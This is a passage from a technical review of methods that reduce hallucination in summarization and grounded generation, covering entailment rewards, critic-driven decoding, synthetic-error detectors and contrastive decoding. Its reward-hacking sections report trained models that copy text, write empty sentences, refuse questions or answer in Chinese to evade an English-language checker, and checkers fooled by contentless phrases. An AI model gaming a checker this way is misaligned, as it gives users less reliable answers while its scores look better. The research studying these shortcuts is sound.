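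RLEF also raised scores on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. Entailment rose from 94.1% to 99.4% and Q² from 74.3 to 77.6. An earlier model trained on human comparisons of summaries scored 94.6% on entailment and 74.2 on Q². Those comparisons covered overall quality, so a test of entailment alone favours RLEF. Roit and colleagues collected no human ratings on this dataset.

### Why the reward beat filtering and tagging

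The filtered, tagged and RLEF models were all trained with the same classifier, but using it as a reward produced much larger gains. The RLEF model with α = 0.2 had nearly the same ROUGE-L as the tagged model, but the classifier accepted 83.2% of its summaries, compared with 71.6% for the tagged model.

One reason is that many references that survive the filter may still be unfaithful. The classifier passed 60% of the training pairs, but if the training references are about as good as the test references that people rated (23.6% faithful), at most 40% of the pairs that passed are faithful. A model that imitates them will still learn to add unsupported details. RLEF scores the model's own summaries, so it can also correct mistakes that are rare in the references, such as confusing two people in an article. However, the comparison does not rule out a better filter, because Roit and colleagues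 report results for only one threshold.

Filtering works better when it can remove part of a reference. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) used an off-the-shelf NLI model to clean summaries of statistical charts. They wrote out each chart as a line of text with its title, axis labels and values, then deleted every summary sentence with an entailment score below 0.3. A filter can't delete single sentences this way in XSum, where each reference is only one sentence long and has to be kept or discarded whole.

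In a sample of 50 outputs, the number with hallucinations fell from 18 to 4 after training on the cleaned summaries. Crowdworkers rated 50 outputs from each model and reported outside information in 17% of cases, down from 38%, and correct values in 76%, up from 56%. The filter handled only 69 of 100 checked summaries correctly, perhaps because the NLI model had learned from prose rather than lists of numbers. Filtering also made the generated summaries shorter, and 28% of them had only one sentence.

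Ul Islam and colleagues also tested directly whether unsupported references cause hallucinations. They inserted sentences made up by a language model into the clean summaries of a chart dataset. They found no hallucinations in 50 outputs from a model trained on the clean version, and 27 hallucinations in 50 outputs from a model trained on the altered version.

### Faithfulness at the cost of detail

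Roit and colleagues examined how RLEF changed summaries in 60 cases where the classifier's verdict switched during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail. For example, a summary of a death at a water park no longer mentioned that the arrests were "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13 cases it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In 16 cases it had made a different main claim, and in 8 it had replaced a person or thing. Some cases fell into more than one group.

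A summary should leave out details the article doesn't support, but the reward also favours leaving out details that are merely difficult to verify. The human ratings barely measure this loss. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea, and they marked down non-central details as a lack of conciseness. Neither question would penalise a summary for omitting the reason for an arrest. The fall in ROUGE-L isn't good evidence of lost information either, since ROUGE also rewards unsupported details that match the reference.

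The summaries also became slightly more extractive, with the share of their words found in the article rising from 68.9% to 75.0%. Removing invented names would explain some of that increase. A measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model was not copying whole sentences.

With the same settings, the 220-million-parameter version of T5 cut its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries, while the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed the length of theirs only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model more reliably gives uninformative summaries a low probability, which makes the drift penalty more effective.

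### Copying and other shortcuts in later work

Researchers still use entailment classifiers as rewards. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses them to train models for medical diagnosis and legal questions. Its reward gives support from the evidence twice as much weight as each of the other two parts. Such tasks often need answers several sentences long, which give a model more ways to raise its score than a one-sentence summary does.

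Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that pass, then

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

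In a set of human-labelled answers, 98.1% of copied sentences had support, compared with 87.8% of self-written ones. A model with those rates could raise its score from 0.88 to 0.98 by copying everything instead of nothing, without getting any more reliable at writing its own sentences.

Training had this effect in practice. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

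| Training | Reward | Copied words | Answer length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

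The drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model then refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. A penalty on copying led it to refuse most questions. Pham and colleagues conclude that penalising one shortcut leads the model to use another, because any sentence that the checker can't reject is still rewarded.

Their alternative gives credit to a sentence only if it is the model's own wording, adds something beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. Training then compares each sentence with the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 24.8% of its sentences unsupported,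 down from 33.2%. The test for copying detects only exact runs of words, so a close paraphrase still gets full credit. The method also makes models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found a different series of shortcuts in a model that searches medical texts before answering. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that can fail. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back up to 216, but the model stopped searching in 98% of cases and relied on what it had learned in training. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the model then began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker couldn't assess properly. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

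Rewarding completeness as well as support should discourage omissions. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) scores clinical summaries on both, without human-written references. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model had fewer omissions and hallucinations than the model it started from. But rewarding completeness is risky if the reward ignores relevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward based partly on the number of supported claims gave off-topic claims as much credit as relevant ones.

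### Errors of the checker

A checker's accuracy on a standard test doesn't show how well it will work as a reward. Ji, Kwak and colleagues compared four checkers, including a medical language model that judged each claim by the probabilities it gave to the possible verdicts. It called more than 97% of claims neutral, so nearly every answer got the same score and the scores gave no useful signal for training. A small classifier trained on medical NLI data gave more varied verdicts on the same claims. The language model's short extracts were partly to blame, since giving it longer ones raised the share of claims it accepted from 0% to 36%.

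Training with the small classifier also produced the answers most similar to physicians', scoring 0.600 against 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini. Ji, Kwak and colleagues see this as an advantage of a moderate reward over a strong one. However, the model trained with the uninformative checker scored 0.599, so the entailment reward seems to have made almost no difference on this measure. Each result comes from a single training run.

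A checker that gives useful scores may still respond to the wrong features of a text. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases with no factual content to summaries and scored them again. AlignScore's score for a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they appended a statement that the summary "entails the information the document discusses". Such additions raised several checkers' scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. During reinforcement learning, a summarizer could produce phrases like these by chance and be rewarded for them. A drift penalty would help, since a summarizer rarely writes them before this training.

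Combining checkers can also help if their mistakes differ. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generated two similar summaries of each document and scored both with two lightweight checkers, one based on NLI and the other on similarity to the source. They kept a pair only if both checkers scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred text more likely than the rejected one, relative to its starting point. Like RLEF, this method requires only source documents, but it uses the checkers' rankings rather than their raw scores. In early experiments, Ye and colleagues found that using raw scores as rewards often made models lose their earlier abilities unless both the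 summarizer and the checker were large.

On XSum, the AlignScore of BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters started at 86.1 and reached 88.7. Training on one checker alone sometimes lowered the score, and GPT-J fell from 59.7 to 54.1 with the NLI-based checker. Requiring the checkers to agree usually helped, but on TL;DR it slightly lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J compared with using both checkers without the filter. AlignScore was not used in training, so it is better evidence than the two checkers' own scores. However, it is an automatic measure with the weakness that Ramprasad and Wallace found, and the study had no human raters.

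The summaries lost detail here too. When GPT-4o-mini compared overall quality, it chose the summaries written before this training in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Its explanations favoured the more detailed summaries, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their models reduced the risk of error by leaving details out.

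## A classifier that steers generation word by word: critic-driven decoding

*Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (Lango and Dušek, 2023) uses a classifier, called a critic, to score each likely next word while the generator is writing. The generator itself stays unchanged, whereas a checker used as a reward judges finished texts and training then changes the generator. The critic learns from the generator's own training pairs and from errors that a program makes, so nobody has to label anything.

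### The decoding rule

A generator gives each possible next word $y_t$ a probability $P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$, where *x* is the data and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Let *c* be the event that the text matches the data. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the next word on the condition that *c* holds:

$$P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,c)=\frac{P(c\mid y_{\le t},x)\;P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{P(c\mid y_{<t},x)}.$$

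The denominator doesn't involve the new word, so it is the same for every candidate and can't change their order. That leaves the generator's probability for the word, multiplied by the critic's probability that the text including that word matches the data. Lango and Dušek work with logarithms and add a weight λ for the critic's influence:

$$\text{score}(y_t)=\ln P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)+\lambda\,\ln P(c\mid y_{\le t},x).$$

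Suppose the data gives Ann Lee's birthplace as Leeds, and the text so far is "Ann Lee is a drummer from". The probabilities below are made up, and the last two columns are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Next word | Generator | Critic | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Leeds | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| London | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

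On its own, the generator would write "York", which it rates 1.67 times as probable as "Leeds". The critic scores "Leeds" nine times as high as "York", and with λ = 1 that easily outweighs the generator's ratio. With λ = 0.25, the value Lango and Dušek used on WebNLG, the critic's factor of 9 shrinks to its fourth root, 1.73, which is just enough for "Leeds" to be chosen.

To save time, the critic scores only the generator's five most probable words, so it can't promote a correct word that the generator ranks sixth or lower. Raising the limit to 15 made little difference. The critic is also unreliable on text that is only a few words long, so λ starts at a fifth of its full value and reaches the full value at the fifth word.

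Yang and Klein had already used a similar formula in 2021, in a system called FUDGE, to control properties such as formality. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls this family classifier-guided decoding.

### Five ways to make errors

The critic needs examples of text that matches the data and text that doesn't. For matching text, Lango and Dušek use every beginning of a reference text. In one example, the data describes a ship with an MTU Friedrichshafen engine and the reference starts "The A-Rosa Luna is powered by", so "The", "The A-Rosa" and "The A-Rosa Luna" all count as correct. They tried five ways of making incorrect beginnings and trained a separate critic on each.

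| Critic | How a program makes the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Replaces the last word of a correct beginning with one from another text | "The A-Rosa operated" |
| Random sentence | Replaces a word or a whole sentence at random, then keeps every beginning from that point on | "The Cruises Luna is" |
| Plausible word | Replaces the last word with one that a language model finds likely without seeing the data | "The A-Rosa Luna powers" |
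| Generator's word | Does the same with the generator, which sees the data | "The A-Rosa Luna is supplied" |
| Generator's text | Has the generator write a whole text, then keeps every beginning from its first departure from the reference | "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" |

The beginning of a reference text always lacks the facts that come later, so the critic learns to accept incomplete text and has little basis for penalising omissions. It also learns to accept whatever the references contain. If a reference names a band that isn't in the table, as the one for Michael Dahlquist does, the critic will treat the band's name as correct. WebNLG suits the method because its references rarely add anything to the data, but Lango and Dušek warn that the critic may be less effective on noisier data.

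### Results on WebNLG and OpenDialKG

Lango and Dušek used BART-base, a small version of BART, as the generator and fine-tuned it on each task's references. The NLI score in the table below comes from Dušek and Kasner's entailment measure. Five language-processing experts rated 100 WebNLG texts from each system without knowing which system had produced them. A major hallucination is a fact that the data doesn't support.

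| Critic | F-score on its own made-up errors | WebNLG: NLI | WebNLG: major hallucinations | WebNLG: omissions | OpenDialKG: NLI | OpenDialKG: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 40% | 25% | 0.748 | 11.7 |
| Random word | 0.970 | 0.855 | 30% | 20% | 0.796 | 9.7 |
| Random sentence | 0.975 | 0.868 | 29% | 27% | 0.754 | 11.9 |
| Plausible word | 0.798 | 0.859 | 29% | 23% | 0.713 | 10.4 |
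| Generator's word | 0.718 | 0.834 | 37% | 26% | 0.739 | 10.8 |
| Generator's text | 0.714 | 0.839 | 37% | 26% | 0.712 | 11.4 |

On WebNLG, three of the critics cut major hallucinations by about a quarter. A difference of ten texts in a hundred could be chance, but three differently trained critics produced almost the same result, which makes it more convincing. The random-word critic helped most with complex inputs, lowering the rate by 20 percentage points for those with five or more facts. The random-sentence critic raised the NLI score more on subjects absent from training (0.783 to 0.820) than on familiar ones (0.889 to 0.909). As expected, omissions showed no consistent change.

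OpenDialKG contains conversations in which each utterance comes with the facts it expresses. Here the random-word critic raised the NLI score by almost 5 points but lowered BLEU by 2. Lango and Dušek read the outputs and saw no loss of quality. BLEU is weak evidence in this case because a reply can express the same facts in many ways. More concerning, three of the five critics lowered the NLI score, including the plausible-word critic, which had been one of the best on WebNLG.

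The critics trained on the generator's own words and texts helped least, although those examples might seem closest to the errors the critic has to catch. Lango and Dušek conclude only that a critic doesn't have to learn from the generator it will steer. Their ship example suggests why these critics did poorly. The generator wrote "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long and is powered by MTU Friedrichsburger". Only the last word is wrong, but the program labels every beginning from "125.8m" onwards as an error because that is where the text departs from the reference. Seven of those eight beginnings are correct, and a critic trained on such labels learns to reject good paraphrases. Examples made with random words are cruder, but they mostly avoid this problem because a random word is rarely correct.

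All five critics classified at least 92% of their validation examples correctly, including the two that barely helped. Lango and Dušek note that a critic that does well on made-up errors may not do well during generation. The F-scores rank the critics in nearly the same order as the WebNLG NLI scores, so they are of some use. But they are hard to compare because the mix of correct and incorrect examples evidently differed between critics. Rejecting "The Cruises Luna" is also much easier than rejecting "Friedrichsburger".

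BART-base was small even in 2023, and Duong and colleagues later retested the critic on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some newer decoding methods need no trained critic. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the probability of words that the source supports. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) has the model check its own words during generation and regenerate the doubtful parts.

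### Finding the unsupported words

In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) also use made-up errors to train a classifier, which marks the unsupported words in a finished text. They blank out some of the words in a reference, and BART fills the gaps without seeing the source. "Ann Lee is a drummer from Leeds" might become "Ann Lee is a singer from London". A program then finds the smallest set of edits between the two versions and labels the changed words, here "singer" and "London", as hallucinated. Like Lango and Dušek's labels, these can be wrong, since a harmless synonym also counts as a change.

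Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on Chinese-English translations and on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The table gives its F-score for finding unsupported words. The last column gives the F-score that flagging every word would get, calculated from the share of words that are unsupported.

| Texts | Unsupported words | Detector | Flagging every word |
|---|---|---|---|
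| Translations, Transformer | 18.1% | 65.8 | 31 |
| Translations, mBART | 11.1% | 41.9 | 20 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46.1% | 63.7 | 63 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9% | 65.9 | 69 |
| Summaries, Transformer | 46.7% | 61.7 | 64 |
| Summaries, BERT-based | 37.5% | 55.5 | 55 |

The detector clearly works on translations. On summaries, its F-scores were no better than those for flagging every word, although it flagged only about half of them. A rule that flags a word if neither it nor a synonym appears in the article did nearly as well as the detector, with scores between 53 and 64. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the detector missed relevant facts because its input was limited to 512 tokens, which meant cutting an average of 158 tokens from each article.

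Even an imperfect detector can improve training. Zhou and colleagues trained a translation model partly on machine-made translations. When they ignored the words the detector flagged during training, BLEU rose from 19.3 to 20.3. Labels for single words remain scarce, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on synthesised ones.

### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

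A classifier trained on artificial errors is useful only if it also detects the errors that models make. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that artificial and natural errors in translation differ fundamentally. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) likewise warn that good results on artificial errors may not transfer to natural ones.

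Four studies make it possible to compare artificial errors with real, human-labelled ones as training data. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained some classifiers on artificial errors and others on 2,000 hand-labelled XSum summaries. The artificial errors were either swapped names and numbers, which Kryściński and colleagues had used for FactCC, or low-ranked paraphrases from a language model. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input. They created artificial errors by editing either the source or the reference so that the two no longer matched.

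Zhou and colleagues trained their detector with and without human labels to find errors in English-German translations. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that must present a given list of arguments for and against a proposal. They created artificial errors by changing the list but not the response. Removing an argument that the response mentions makes that mention a hallucination, and adding one that it doesn't mention creates an omission.

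Every score in the table is for detecting real errors.

| Study and task | Measure | Trained on artificial errors | Trained on real errors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett, XSum | Balanced accuracy | 51–54% | 66–79% | 50% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, news summaries | F-score | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, dialogue | F-score | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, restaurant descriptions | F-score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
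| Zhou and colleagues, translation | Product of F-scores for right and wrong words | 34.3 | 46.7 | – |
| Chang and colleagues, added arguments | Area under the curve | 0.953 | 0.920 (both kinds) | 0.5 |
| Chang and colleagues, omitted arguments | Area under the curve | 0.905 | 0.956 (both kinds) | 0.5 |

In the first three studies, real errors were much better training data than artificial ones. The classifiers had learned the artificial errors well. Goyal and Durrett's classifier scored over 90% on new examples of the same kind, and the restaurant probe had an F-score of 0.99. Yet on real errors that probe did no better than random guessing at the most favourable rate. Wrong labels can't explain this, because people had checked the artificial errors. The artificial errors must have differed from real ones in ways that affected the probe.

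Goyal and Durrett found that about 60% of BART's errors on XSum introduced new information, while the swaps mostly altered names, numbers and pronouns already in the text. On CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset whose summaries stay closer to their articles, the artificial errors worked better. Classifiers trained on them scored 64% to 77%, while the best classifier trained on real XSum errors scored only 55.9%. Real errors from one dataset can therefore be worse training data for another than artificial ones, because a classifier's performance depends on how closely its training errors match those it will face.

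The results from Chang and colleagues support this. Their artificial errors, like the real ones they tested, added or dropped a whole argument. For partial or otherwise ambiguous omissions, the score fell from 0.905 to 0.756, below the 0.834 for simple word matching. Their training also relied on human annotators, who had confirmed that the original responses were free of errors.

Artificial errors can also become too easy to detect. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with 4 billion parameters on errors from a fixed generator. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round, then fell to 73.6 in the second. When they also trained the generator to write errors that the detector sometimes missed, the score reached 84.4. Training the generator required safeguards, because it could earn a high reward by writing a faithful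 answer, which the detector would be right not to flag. The detector's initial training also used human labels, so the method reduces the need for annotation but does not remove it.

### Small detectors and false alarms

A critic has to be fast because it runs several times for each word. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, built a detector with only 125 million parameters. Alongside the usual classification loss, they minimise

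$$\max\big(0,\;\alpha+d(x,y^{+})-d(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is a faithful text, $y^{-}$ is a hallucinated one, and *d* is the distance between the detector's internal representations of two texts. The loss reaches zero once the hallucinated text is farther from the source than the faithful one by at least the margin α.

The detector's F-score was 69.5, compared with 68.8 for GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and it took 0.03 seconds per text instead of 2.01. At those speeds, checking five candidates for each word of a 25-word sentence, one after another, would take about 4 seconds with the detector and about 4 minutes with GPT-4o. But 40% of the detector's alarms were false, compared with 14% of GPT-4o's, and its F-score on summaries was 41.4, compared with 63.6 for GPT-4o. The detector was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in texts from six language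 models. Like Si and colleagues' FaithLens, it takes little compute to run but depends on earlier human labels.

Real labels have a further weakness. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. In the PsiloQA training set, 96% of the examples contain hallucinations, and a detector trained on it flagged too much in datasets with few errors. This tendency can be serious for a detector that screens finished texts. It matters less for a critic that steers generation, because any factor that raises or lowers all the candidates' probabilities equally cancels out.

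*HalluPeer* (2026) shows that good detection can come with many false alarms. Its detector, trained entirely on synthetic errors in scientific peer reviews, found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the error-free reviews, or about 250, so fewer than one in ten of its flags was correct.

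## Comparing the model with itself without the source: contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding also steers generation word by word, but without a trained critic. It computes the probabilities of the next word twice, once with the source and once with the source hidden. A word that becomes much more likely when the source is present probably comes from the source, while one that is likely even when the source is hidden is likely because of what the model learned in training. Filippova compared models with and without the source to find noisy references, and contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison during generation.

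### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a simple version called context-aware decoding (CAD). Let $p_+(y_t)$ be the probability of the next word given the source, the user's request and the text so far, and let $p_-(y_t)$ be its probability given only the request and the text so far. CAD picks the next word from

$$\tilde p(y_t)\;\propto\;p_+(y_t)\left(\frac{p_+(y_t)}{p_-(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

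rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio is above 1 for words that the source makes more likely and below 1 for words that it makes less likely. The strength α sets how much the ratio counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In one of their examples, the source lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many the country has won. The language model LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct before 2022. Suppose the model considers only two answers, with these made-up probabilities:

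| Next word | With the source | Without it | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The source multiplies the probability of "Three" by 4 and that of "Two" by 0.67. With α = 1, "Three" scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and "Two" scores 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. Any α above about 0.23 changes the answer from "Two" to "Three".

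Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models without any further training. They scored news summaries with FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. Their question-answering tests included Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs each question with a document that answers it, and NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in the document with another name that a faithful model should give instead. MemoTrap's prompts call for a proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than early", so the instruction serves as the source. The table shows scores before and after adding CAD.

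| Test | LLaMA (30 billion parameters) | FLAN-T5 (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, FactKB | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| XSum, FactKB | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 18.7 → 22.0 | 19.4 → 20.0 |
| NQ-Swap, exact answers | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| MemoTrap, exact answers | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| NQ, exact answers | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on NQ-Swap nearly quadrupled, though it still missed most of the replacement answers. FLAN-T5 gained less and lost three points on ordinary NQ, which was part of its training data. In a separate comparison of OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with model size. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

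The summarization results may overstate the value of the comparison. Shi and colleagues generated summaries by random sampling, and CAD also makes sampling less random. If every word were equally likely without the source, CAD with α = 0.5 would raise each probability to the power 1.5, which favours words that were already probable. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) removed this effect in *AdaCAD* by always choosing the most probable word. With Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), CAD had a slightly lower AlignScore than ordinary decoding on CNN/Daily Mail (91.0 against 91.4) and XSum (84.3 against 85.3). Llama 3 was a stronger model with less room to improve, so this result doesn't show that the earlier gains came only from less random sampling. Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments with eight models and again found higher FactKB scores, with a trade-off against ROUGE as α increased.

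### Correcting only uncertain words

A year before CAD, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used a similar correction but applied it only when the summarizer was uncertain. Their score for a candidate word is

$$\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[H_t\ge\tau]\,\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the article and $y_{<t}$ is the summary so far. With λ = 1, the difference between the two logarithms is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the article and the word. The second probability comes from a separate language model trained on XSum articles and summaries. $H_t$ is the entropy of the summarizer's prediction,

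$$H_t=-\sum_y p(y\mid x,y_{<t})\log p(y\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. The correction applies only if the entropy reaches the threshold τ.

Apart from the threshold and the separate model, CAD ranks words as PMI decoding would with λ = α/(1 + α), which follows from dividing the logarithm of CAD's score by 1 + α. CAD with α = 1 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.5. Van der Poel and colleagues used λ = 0.66 for BART, equivalent to an α of about 1.9, and λ = 0.13 for a smaller Transformer, equivalent to an α of about 0.15.

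The threshold matters because grammar makes many words predictable with or without the source. After "jailed for causing the death", the word "of" might have a probability of 0.95 either way, which gives it a PMI of zero. A stray word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 when the source is present has a PMI of log 10, or 2.3, so full PMI decoding would rank it above "of" and ruin the sentence. With the threshold, the correction isn't applied here because the model is confident in "of". Applying PMI at every word lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%, compared with 0.977% when using the threshold.

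Uncertainty is also somewhat higher where hallucinations begin. Van der Poel and colleagues measured entropy on the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. For one summarizer, it averaged 3.1 at the first word of a hallucination and 2.4 at supported words. For the other, the averages were 4.2 and either 3.7 or 3.8 (the paper's text and appendix disagree). Both summarizers' entropy thresholds for applying the correction were about 3.6. This is below the second summarizer's average for supported words, so the correction probably applied to many words that didn't need it.

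The effect on finished summaries was small. FACTScore and FactCC in the table below are both automatic measures of faithfulness, and higher is better.

| Summarizer | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 → 0.249 | 0.155 → 0.167 | 0.221 → 0.193 |
| BART | 0.372 → 0.372 | 0.126 → 0.128 | 0.232 → 0.227 |

Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained for XSum, whereas FactCC's was trained on CNN/Daily Mail. But FACTScore uses the detector from Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, which did no better on XSum summaries than flagging every word. Without human ratings, there is little evidence that the summaries became more faithful. Van der Poel and colleagues also used human labels, in the 500 marked references from the test set, to help choose λ and τ.

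In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead compare a word's probability given the article with its probability given only the article's topic. This penalises words that are typical of the topic, such as those likely to appear in any football report. They report more faithful summaries on XSum.

### Where the comparison fails

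The correction can replace a right answer with a wrong one when the source supports a word that was already likely without the source. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team, which "owns the two longest winning streaks", the longer being 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, a model answered "111" with ordinary sampling but "two" with CAD. Suppose, for illustration, that "111" has a probability of 0.8 with the passage and 0.5 without it, while "two" has 0.1 and 0.005. With α = 1, "111" scores 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and "two" scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so "two" wins because the passage raises its probability by a much larger factor.

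Wang and colleagues measured this damage on 500 questions by editing the passages to contain the answers that Llama 3 had given from memory. Ordinary decoding gave those answers 88.2% of the time, but CAD with α = 1 gave them only 64.0%. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the model's memory, CAD raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%.

The comparison doesn't help when a model takes the wrong content from the source. When a summarizer confused B.B. King with the publicist Angela Moore, the article made both names much more likely, so CAD would boost both, and nothing in its formula favours the right one. An example from van der Poel and colleagues shows a similar problem. The article describes a driver who killed one man on a motorbike. The Transformer's ordinary summary correctly mentioned one man, but with PMI decoding it wrote that the crash had "killed a couple".

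The strength α is hard to set because questions differ in how much the source contradicts the model's memory. Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each of five ordinary question-answering datasets, and the best values were 0.25 or 0.5. With these values, the smaller Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) averaged 59.2%, up from 43.3% with α = 1 but still below the 62.9% it averaged with ordinary decoding, which applies no correction.

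CAD also takes longer because it runs the model twice. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) puts its computation time at twice that of ordinary decoding. The second prompt adds relatively few tokens because it leaves out the source. For short answers, Lee and colleagues counted 18% more tokens. CAD also needs the probabilities of all candidate words, which commercial services often don't provide.

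Some methods avoid the second pass by using signals inside the model. DoLa compares the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's, as *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) explains. Both layers have access to the source, so the difference between them doesn't isolate what the source contributes. SIRA, from *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026), is closer to CAD. It is designed for models that describe images, where the image is the source. It runs the early layers once, then splits only the later ones into two branches and masks the visual information in one of them.

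### Adapting the strength to each word

AdaCAD, the adaptive variant with the most testing, replaces the fixed α with a value computed afresh for each word. That value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

$$\alpha_t=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_-\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_++p_-).$$

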